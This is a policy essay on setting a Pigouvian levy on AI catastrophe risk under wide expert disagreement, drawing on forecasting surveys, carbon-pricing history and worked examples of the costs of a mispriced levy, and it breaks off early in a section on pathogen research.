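# Setting a Tax or Premium on AI Catastrophe Risk When Experts Disagree About the Odds

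## What a risk levy is, and how far apart the estimates are

A Pigouvian levy is a charge equal to the expected harm that one more unit of an activity imposes on other people. It is named after the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out some costs and that a tax can add them. Governments tax tobacco and carbon emissions partly for this reason. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer candidate for such a levy, because some of the people who build the most capable systems say those systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. The levy would make a developer pay in advance for whatever it adds to that danger. To set the levy, a regulator has to know how likely a catastrophe is, but published estimates range from far below one per cent to well above 50 per cent.

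### External harm and Pigou's remedy

A factory owner who burns coal pays for the coal, the workers and the machines, but not for the harm the smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call this harm an external cost, or externality. Because the owner doesn't pay for it, the factory burns more coal than it otherwise would. Pigou, whose examples included industrial smoke, proposed a tax to make the owner bear that cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) states that the tax rate should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm done by one more unit. An owner who faces such a tax cuts the smoke wherever cutting costs less than paying, and keeps burning coal where the product is worth more than its full cost, including the harm from the smoke. Critics object that a firm can treat the tax as a fee and carry on polluting. On Pigou's reasoning, that is the right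 result as long as the fee matches the harm, so the tax depends on getting the rate right.

Smoke does its damage every day, and doctors can count the patients. An AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. What a developer imposes on others is a chance of harm, so the levy becomes a product of two numbers:

levy = added probability × loss

The added probability is how much one activity raises the chance of catastrophe. For AI, a natural unit of activity is the training run, the long computation in which a developer produces a new model. The loss is the money value of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

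Suppose a training run could cause a loss of $10 trillion. A levy equal to the expected loss would be $1 million if the run adds a 1 in 10 million chance of that loss, $100 million if it adds 1 in 100,000, and $10 billion if it adds 1 in 1,000. A developer who expects a profit of $2 billion before the levy would go ahead at either of the lower levies but abandon the run at $10 billion. Experts who agree about the loss and the formula can therefore still disagree about whether the run should take place. A regulator who sets the levy at $100 million undercharges by a factor of 100 if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and overcharges by the same factor if it is 1 in 10 million.

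### What to charge, and when

Every levy has a base, the measured quantity on which it is charged, such as tonnes of carbon. Nobody can directly measure how much a model adds to the probability of catastrophe, so a regulator would have to use a proxy base, something it can measure and believes to rise and fall with the risk. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Two developers who use the same compute would pay the same levy, even if one takes far more care. Faivre and Cen cite a warning from the economic literature that corrective taxes work badly when the harm is hard to estimate, or when the state cannot adjust the charge for everything that affects the expected harm. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe.

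The timing of a charge also matters. A firm pays an ex-ante charge (a tax, fee or premium) before any harm, based on an estimate of the risk, and an ex-post charge (damages or a tax) after harm has occurred, based on what happened. Where experts disagree, the ex-post charge is attractive because a court that awards damages can examine the actual harm and does not have to forecast anything. Its weakness is the judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay for all the harm it may cause and so is not fully deterred by liability. A company worth $1 trillion can pay at most a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. If its training run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss, its expected liability is at most $1 billion, while the expected harm is $10 billion. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages. Lawmakers can demand a compulsory premium, a payment for insurance or state indemnity that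 a firm must make in order to operate, but then the insurer or the state has to estimate the probability.

A levy is a price instrument, which sets what an activity costs and lets the amount of it adjust. A quantity instrument, such as a cap, permit or approval, sets how much of the activity may take place. A regulator needs a probability of catastrophe to calculate a Pigouvian levy. It can draw up a cap or an approval test without writing one down, although the strictness of the cap will imply a view of that probability.

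### The published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts on the various risks to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider it the best-executed exercise of its kind and use its results to show how deeply forecasters disagree. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among the superforecasters, the 75th percentile was 1%, and the 25th was too close to zero to read off the chart. For extinction by 2030, which is closer to the period an actual levy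 would cover, the median was 0.02% for the AI experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters, a 200-fold difference. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were paid if they succeeded, but few changed their minds.

AI Impacts, a research group, polls people who have published at the leading academic venues for AI, a much larger and less practised crowd. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected the answers to the latest wave in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely further progress in AI is to bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment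 of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

A median hides most of the disagreement. The 2023 wave, presented in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered the question in the form quoted above. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. A regulator should not treat this narrower range as a consensus, because the models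 have probably absorbed the published polls. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

The most recent panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a wave of questions from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, a lower threshold than extinction. The institute also asked for separate forecasts under a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

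| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
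| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, because of AI | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, because of AI | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

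The rows in this table measure different things, so the two 10% figures match only by coincidence. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could also include a future in which billions of people survive but have no control over what happens to them, and they could have any century in mind.

No row fits a loss of $10 trillion either. The loss in the invented example is much smaller than the catastrophes in most of the surveys. If one tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people died, $10 trillion would come to about $12,000 for each of the 830 million deaths. The loss is also a hundred times larger than the $100 billion event to which the median expert gave a 62% probability. Even a single category can be too wide for setting a levy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,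 "catastrophic" financial loss starts at $100 billion and extends past $10 trillion, so two experts who agree on the probability of such a loss may still have levies in mind that differ a hundredfold.

Some individuals have given higher estimates than the panels. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considered 10% within a decade not unreasonable but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey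 Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also includes a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Low estimates from named people are much harder to find than high ones, because sceptics tend to reject the exercise of estimating the odds. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and gave no number. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to giving one. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put a techno-optimist near 0.015%. They were commenting on the word and offered no forecast. The lowest actual forecasts therefore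 come from the superforecasters of 2022, whose medians are reported without individual names.

### From a total to an added probability

Except for the 2026 panel's two scenarios, every figure above is the total chance that AI from all developers together brings about the outcome. A levy on one training run cannot be based directly on that total. With a 10% chance and a $10 trillion loss, the formula would charge a single run $1 trillion. Ten developers who each trained one model would pay $10 trillion in total for an expected harm of $1 trillion, because each would have paid for the same 10%.

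The obvious fix is to divide the total risk among the training runs. The panel's two scenarios allow a rough attempt, because they show how the forecast changes with the pace of AI progress. The median forecasts of the risk by 2100 differ by 8 percentage points. If 80 runs made the difference between the slow world and the rapid one, each would add 1 in 1,000 to the risk. With 8,000 runs, each would add 1 in 100,000, and with 800,000 runs, each would add 1 in 10 million. The same forecast yields a levy of $10 billion, $100 million or $1 million per run, depending on the number of runs, which nobody knows. The runs probably don't carry equal risk either, because most repeat what existing models can do and a few go beyond it. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only to identify the additional risk "partially". A rapid world presumably differs from a slow one in other ways too, and the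 gap between the two medians may not equal the gap between a typical expert's two forecasts.

The probability of catastrophe that a training run adds also depends on how it affects competitors and what they would do without it, and an answer about 2100 doesn't capture this. If one developer cancels a run and a competitor trains an equivalent model three months later, the cancelled run would have added only the danger of the model arriving three months sooner. If the run would have made competitors hurry, it adds more than its direct effect. A cautious developer that replaces a reckless one might lower the total probability, in which case its levy would be negative.

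Estimates also depend on the precautions that a forecaster assumes. A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor used asteroids as an example. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it, and a forecast that assumed they would succeed would put the risk close to zero, even though the deflection was still necessary. Similarly, an expert may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because she expects governments to regulate, and a regulator who sets a low levy because of her estimate undermines the assumption behind it. Williams states the condition his estimate depends on, but in most surveys the respondents don't state theirs. The commenter added that with AI it is hard even to define a world without precautions, since companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

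Two experts can therefore differ a hundredfold about the total risk and still agree about the risk from a particular run, and the reverse is also possible. The surveys show that informed people disagree enormously, but not which of the three levies in the example is closest to correct.

### Whether such numbers may guide policy

Economists call uncertainty "deep" when no single probability distribution is generally agreed on or well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain and that governments should disregard the probabilities. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can argue from past cases, as motor insurers do, whose choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and the proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will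 lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also argue from theory. Astronomers infer the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

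The essay also argues that a good forecasting record does little to show that someone can estimate very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true odds of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. On questions whose true odds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, another standard way of grading forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, the number needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the floor, so exposing a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 1,000 would take about a trillion forecasts. All three probabilities in the running example are at or below 1 in 1,000, so a forecaster whose habits lead to a $10 billion levy and one whose habits lead to a $1 million levy could have records that no one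 can tell apart. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer questions, but it would require a large stock of rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and we lack such past cases.

They also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They recommend policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

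This argument has more force against a levy than against regulation in general. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a state must be able to explain its impositions to those who bear them, and a company billed $10 billion will certainly ask how the regulator arrived at the figure. Yet charging nothing is also a choice of rate, and under Pigou's formula zero is correct only if the added probability or the loss is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit freedom carries the burden of proof, which is a principle about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Someone whose first concern is the people exposed to the danger could place the burden on the developer instead, and no forecast would settle that disagreement.

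In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published on the website Lawfare, the law professor Tokson (2024) notes that governments have addressed climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds for any of them, though he grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Where a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favours a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. This is a persuasive case for doing something. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill he supports, would have imposed basic safety requirements, which a legislature can write without a probability. But maximin cannot set a levy. If the developer pays and trains the model, the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss, whether it paid $1 million or $100 million. Only a charge high enough to stop the training run removes that outcome,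 and such a charge is effectively a ban. The result would be the same whether the odds of catastrophe were 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000, unless the regulator decided that 1 in 10 million was trivial, which would require at least a rough probability.

Tokson proposes a way to estimate the probability of catastrophe. He breaks the catastrophe into three parts: that researchers build AI of superhuman general ability, that it pursues goals at odds with human interests, and that it then wipes out a displaced humanity. Each part has precedents, he argues, from chess programs to the native animals that invasive species have driven extinct, and one can multiply the estimates for the parts. This makes the disagreement easier to inspect but may not make it smaller. Estimates of 90%, 50% and 50% give 22.5%, while estimates of 10%, 5% and 5% give 0.025%, which is 900 times less, and people on both sides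 can point to the same precedents. The product is also a total probability, which is hard to convert into the probability that one run adds.

A brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses two numbers instead of a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. A plain guess from the visible sides would be 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it is zero once you have seen every side. For AI risks, CSET advises policymakers to add two questions to the usual one: how strong is the evidence that the harm will occur, and how strong is the evidence that it will not?

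If a star cost bystanders $6 million, the levy on a throw would be $1 million at Belief, $2 million at the plain guess and $4 million at Plausibility. That range is workable for a die. But for a training run with little evidence either way, Belief is close to 0 and Plausibility close to 1, so with a $10 trillion loss the levy could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost $10 trillion. This range reflects what experts know more accurately than a median of 10% does. It may also help a regulator decide which tests to demand, since evidence about the particular model would narrow it. To send a bill in the meantime, the regulator would still need a rule for choosing a point within the range, and CSET's two questions do not provide one.

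## Carbon: pricing a disputed harm, and what a wrong price costs

Carbon dioxide is the disputed global harm that governments have tried longest to price. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage that one more tonne of emissions does for as long as it affects the climate, and a Pigouvian tax on carbon would charge that amount per tonne. The United States has no national carbon tax, but its agencies used the social cost of carbon to compare what a proposed rule would cost an industry with the climate damage the rule would prevent.

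### How economists compute the figure

The social cost of carbon is the estimated loss from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, an economist runs a model of the world economy and climate twice, the second time with the extra tonne. The model projects population, output and emissions, converts emissions into warming, and converts warming into lost output with a formula called the damage function. The economist then discounts each future year's losses, shrinking them to a present value, adds them up for each run, and takes the difference between the two totals.

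The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described this procedure as a long chain of tenuous inferences. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he pointed out that one weak link is the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C of warming, so modellers extrapolate from small temperature changes, and many formulas fit those equally well. If two modellers agree that 2°C of warming costs 1% of output, but one makes damage rise with the square of warming and the other with its fourth power, the first predicts a 9% loss at 6°C and the second an 81% loss.

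The discount rate matters at least as much. The present value of $100 of damage a century from now is $13.80 at 2% a year, $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. The rate is low if future people count nearly as much as the living, and high if money spent on them has to earn as much as other investments.

The official US estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide has changed with these choices. White House guidance from 2003, known as Circular A-4, told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7% and to count only domestic effects. According to the National Law Review, the Obama administration departed from the guidance on both points because carbon does its damage worldwide. The first Trump administration returned to domestic damage and the circular's rates, and the Biden administration used newer damage models and lower rates. Lisa Friedman of The New York Times reports values of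 $42 a tonne under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. Argus Media, an energy news service, reports the Biden administration's full range as $120 to $340. A discount rate of 2.5% gives the bottom of that range, and 1.5% gives the top.

The official value thus rose at least 38-fold between two consecutive administrations. Climate science had not changed nearly that much. The administrations disagreed mainly about how much weight to give foreigners and future generations, and more climate research would not have settled that.

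### The estimate since January 2025

On returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group responsible for the estimate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was revisiting the figure. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate and that they would need one in "few to none" of their decisions. He added that even an agency required by a court to count its emissions should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties are "too great".

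The EPA soon followed this instruction. When it proposed in June 2025 to repeal carbon limits for power plants, its analysis put no dollar value on the climate damage (Chemnick, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, 2025). On 12 February 2026 Trump revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had required the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues expected several legal challenges (*What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, 2026). Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. The administration's own analyses also showed costs, ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs*, 2026).

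Clark's list of uncertainties includes the link between warming and economic damage, future growth and population, and the discount rate. Weitzman worried about much the same things and concluded that governments should take the worst cases more seriously. Clark worries that officials will rely too heavily on speculative dollar estimates when they compare them with solid ones, and a figure that has moved 38-fold gives him some support. But a harm with no dollar value tends to drop out of a comparison made in dollars, so omitting the estimate has nearly the same effect as a price of zero, which is lower than the first Trump administration's own figure. Agencies could instead present several scenarios. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) notes that Circular A-4, which Clark tells agencies to follow if they must produce an estimate, allows this when they can't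 say how likely each scenario is.

### The dismal theorem

The official estimates all assume that expected damage is finite, which Weitzman questioned. In a variant of the running example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If a loss ten times larger is ten times less likely, it adds another $10 billion, as does every further tenfold step, so the total grows without limit. If a loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, the steps add $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on, and the total stays below $11.2 billion. Both cases have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly, but only the first makes the expected loss infinite.

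Money losses can't grow forever, because there is only so much to lose. But in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the harm to welfare grows without limit, since each further loss hurts people more as they get poorer. Weitzman supposes that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread and that researchers must infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, a forecaster has to average over bell curves of many widths, and the average has a fat tail. As a disaster grows in scale, its probability then shrinks polynomially while its effect on the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, so the product of the two eventually grows without limit. More data postpones this but never prevents it.

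Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the amount of consumption society should give up today to have one more unit in the future can exceed any limit. Weitzman expected readers to object to an infinite answer, so he put a floor under consumption and tied it to the value a society places on avoiding its own end. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. Any such floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends on the floor chosen and grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

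William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted the theorem's mathematics but disputed how widely it applies. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss of welfare infinite. If the probability density of a very low consumption level c falls in proportion to c to the power k, and people's risk aversion is α, the expected loss is finite as long as k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5. Nordhaus also thought it absurd to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad, because a society that did so would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. He examined past climates and economic collapses and found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply.

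In a 2011 symposium, Robert Pindyck of MIT made the related argument that the infinity disappears once there is any limit on how valuable an extra dollar can become to a desperate society. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) was more committed to his basic ideas than to his particular formulas. He had pointed out in his first reply to Nordhaus that Nordhaus's own models used the welfare function that Nordhaus now found extreme.

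Nordhaus's most useful objection for setting a levy is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. An expected loss may be infinite while a policy's effect on it is finite, for instance if no policy can prevent the worst asteroids. The size of a levy likewise depends on how much one training run adds to the danger, which is hard to estimate. Nordhaus drew his evidence on extreme outcomes from geology and economic history, and AI has no comparable record. The running example avoids an infinite expected loss only because it assumes a maximum loss of $10 trillion.

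### The value of avoiding extinction

Economists have recently begun to ask how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life in safety rules. At that value, a person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

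Jones's model assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the main assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of the simulations.

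The result depends heavily on the disputed probability. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend is nothing, because the lives saved are worth less than the money. On Jones's approximate formula, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about a third of 1%. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction by 2030, even those of the AI experts, are far below that. Few of the simulations use risks that low, because Jones treats every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, so only one simulation in twenty has a risk below 0.1%. Even so, Jones is sure that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Gilson 2026, an article for Stanford's business school).

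*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In its model, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may kill everyone at the outset. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%, 0.28% or 0.001%, depending on whether the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, 1.5 or 2. This coefficient measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much at a coefficient of 1 and a quarter as much at 2. Above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of welfare, which limits the risk of extinction that faster growth can justify. With the same assumptions about AI, the acceptable risk changes about 40,000-fold over a range of coefficients that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable.

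They also calculate what the planner would pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This far exceeds Jones's figure, partly because the payment buys complete safety and a future of very fast growth, whereas Jones allows for spending that only partly works. Neither result depends on great concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this is an advantage for democratic governments, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risk.

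These studies estimate a budget for a whole society. To turn that into a levy on one run, a regulator could estimate the loss using the value of a life. At $10 million each, the lives of the world's 8.3 billion people come to $83,000 trillion, so the levy on a run that added a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would be $8.3 billion. That is nearly as much as the levy in the running example for an added probability of 1 in 1,000. This calculation stretches the method, because the $10 million comes from what Americans pay to avoid small risks, and poorer countries use lower values. But it shows that the size of the loss can be as contentious as its probability.

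### What a wrong levy costs

Any levy will probably be wrong, so it helps to know how much loss the error causes. Suppose developers do the most valuable training runs first. After q runs, the next is worth a − bq to its developer, so each run is worth b less than the one before. Each run causes an expected harm of h to other people, and the levy per run is t.

Developers continue until the next run is worth only the levy, which gives (a − t)/b runs. The best number, at which the next run is worth exactly the harm it does, is (a − h)/b. The two numbers differ by (t − h)/b runs. For a run close to the best number, the gap between its value and its harm is almost nothing, and for the run furthest away it is the full error in the levy. The average gap is therefore half the error, and multiplying it by the number of runs gives

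loss = (t − h)² / (2b)

The same formula covers levies that are too high or too low. Because it squares the error, a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. If a tonne of carbon does $190 of harm, a charge of $5 costs society about 56% more than a charge of $42. The formula holds only if some of the taxed activity would continue under both the actual levy and the correct one. This is realistic for carbon because people would still burn some fuel at any of the official prices. The formula may fail for AI, where the highest levy would stop the activity altogether.

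In the running example, suppose the first run is worth $200 million to its developer and each later run is worth $2 million less than the one before. A levy of $1 million allows about 100 runs, a levy of $100 million allows 50, and a levy of $10 billion allows none. The table gives the loss compared with the best possible levy.

| Levy per run | True harm $1 million | True harm $100 million | True harm $10 billion |
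|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | $2.45 billion | $985 billion |
| $100 million | $2.45 billion | 0 | $492.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 |

The formula does not apply when the true harm or the levy is $10 billion, because the best or actual number of runs is then zero, so the harms and benefits must be added up directly. If the true harm is $10 billion and the levy is only $1 million, 99.5 runs do $995 billion of expected harm and bring their developers about $10 billion, a net loss of $985 billion. If the true harm is $1 million and the levy is $10 billion, society loses the same $10 billion of benefits and avoids about $0.1 billion of harm, a net loss of $9.9 billion. Here, charging too little costs about a hundred times as much as charging too much. The loss from an excessive levy cannot exceed what the runs are worth, but the harm from a levy that is too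 low has no such limit.

A regulator who wants to minimize expected loss should therefore charge the probability-weighted average of the possible harms, not the median. Suppose she thinks a run has a 98% chance of doing $1 million of harm and a 2% chance of doing $10 billion. The average is about $201 million, which is more than even the first run is worth, so no run goes ahead, although she is almost sure that the runs are nearly harmless. She can't count on experience to correct a wrong levy. If each of 100 runs really adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that none causes one, and a levy of $1 million would then look right.

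All this assumes that developers capture the whole benefit of AI. If a run also leads to cheaper goods or new medicines for everyone else, the loss from stopping it is larger than the developer's lost profit. Suppose each run brings the public an extra $4.9 billion, and compare allowing 99.5 runs, as the lowest levy does, with allowing none. If the runs are dangerous, allowing them costs society a net $497 billion or so. If they are nearly harmless, stopping them costs about the same, so setting the levy too low is no longer a worse mistake than setting it too high. If the public benefits are larger still, setting it too high is the worse mistake.

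Public benefits of $4.9 billion a run would be almost 50 times what the average run earns its developer. That figure is more plausible if one expects AI to transform the economy, but people who expect this often consider AI more dangerous as well. Jones cites his earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. However, a levy may only delay a beneficial run until developers can show that it is safe, and a delay does less harm than a permanent loss.

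A regulator who can't put a probability on either case could use α-maxmin, a rule that Farber discusses. It takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected outcomes, and a more cautious regulator sets a higher α, the weight on the worst. A weight of just over 1% is enough to stop the runs if they have no public benefits, but it takes 50% if each run has public benefits of $4.9 billion. The maximin strategy that Tokson favours gives the worst outcome all the weight.

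### Choosing the target first

In 1971 the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way to tax pollution without measuring the harm. The government decides how much pollution it will accept, sets a tax, and raises or lowers the tax until polluters meet the target. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply cut the most, so society reaches the target at the lowest cost. Baumol and Oates left the choice of target to political judgement.

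Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz applied this approach to carbon. The commission they led took the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement as given and concluded in 2017 that prices of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030 would be consistent with it, provided governments also had supportive policies in place. Weitzman took a similar position in a book with Gernot Wagner, which Farber quotes, calling for a carbon price high enough that the world will "never get to anything close to 6 °C". To set such a price, a government needs to know what it costs to cut emissions, which it can learn within a few years by watching how emitters respond. The damage from a tonne, by contrast, takes more than a century to appear.

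For AI, the obvious target would be a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, say 1 in 10,000 a year. A climate target works because scientists can measure temperatures and governments can count tonnes of carbon. Nobody could measure whether AI developers were under the ceiling, so the regulator would have to rely on the disputed estimate to check compliance.

A spending target would be easier to check. Jones's results support spending at least 1% of American output, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year. A regulator could look for a levy that raises that sum, but no levy does in the running example. Revenue peaks at $5 billion, when 50 training runs are taxed at $100 million each. The government would have to tax something broader than training runs or find most of the money elsewhere.

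The regulator could also set a target for the number of large runs, or for their total training compute, and enforce it equally well with a cap or a levy. In the example, a levy of $100 million holds developers to 50 runs and a levy of $160 million to 20. She could find these rates by trial and error, without any forecast of catastrophe. But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while one of the 50 runs might carry most of the danger. Choosing 50 as the best number also depends on an estimate that each run does $100 million of expected harm, which for a $10 trillion loss means an added probability of 1 in 100,000. A regulator might instead choose 50 because her staff can examine that many models in a year. She could then explain the levy to the developers who pay it, though she would still have to show that the examinations make the models safer.

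## Pathogen research: a proposed charge when estimates differed by many orders of magnitude

A dangerous pathogen experiment is more like an AI training run than a tonne of carbon dioxide is, because it usually harms nobody but in rare cases might harm millions. In 2012 two research groups published work in which they had modified H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in people, so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters argued that the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. Scientists' estimates of the chance that this would happen differed by a factor of about 40 million.

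### Two chains of probabilities

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does such research. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handled closely regulated pathogens reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four safety levels. That is a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. The estimate multiplies this rate by the chance that one infected worker sets off a global outbreak, which is between 5% and 60% in models of influenza spread.

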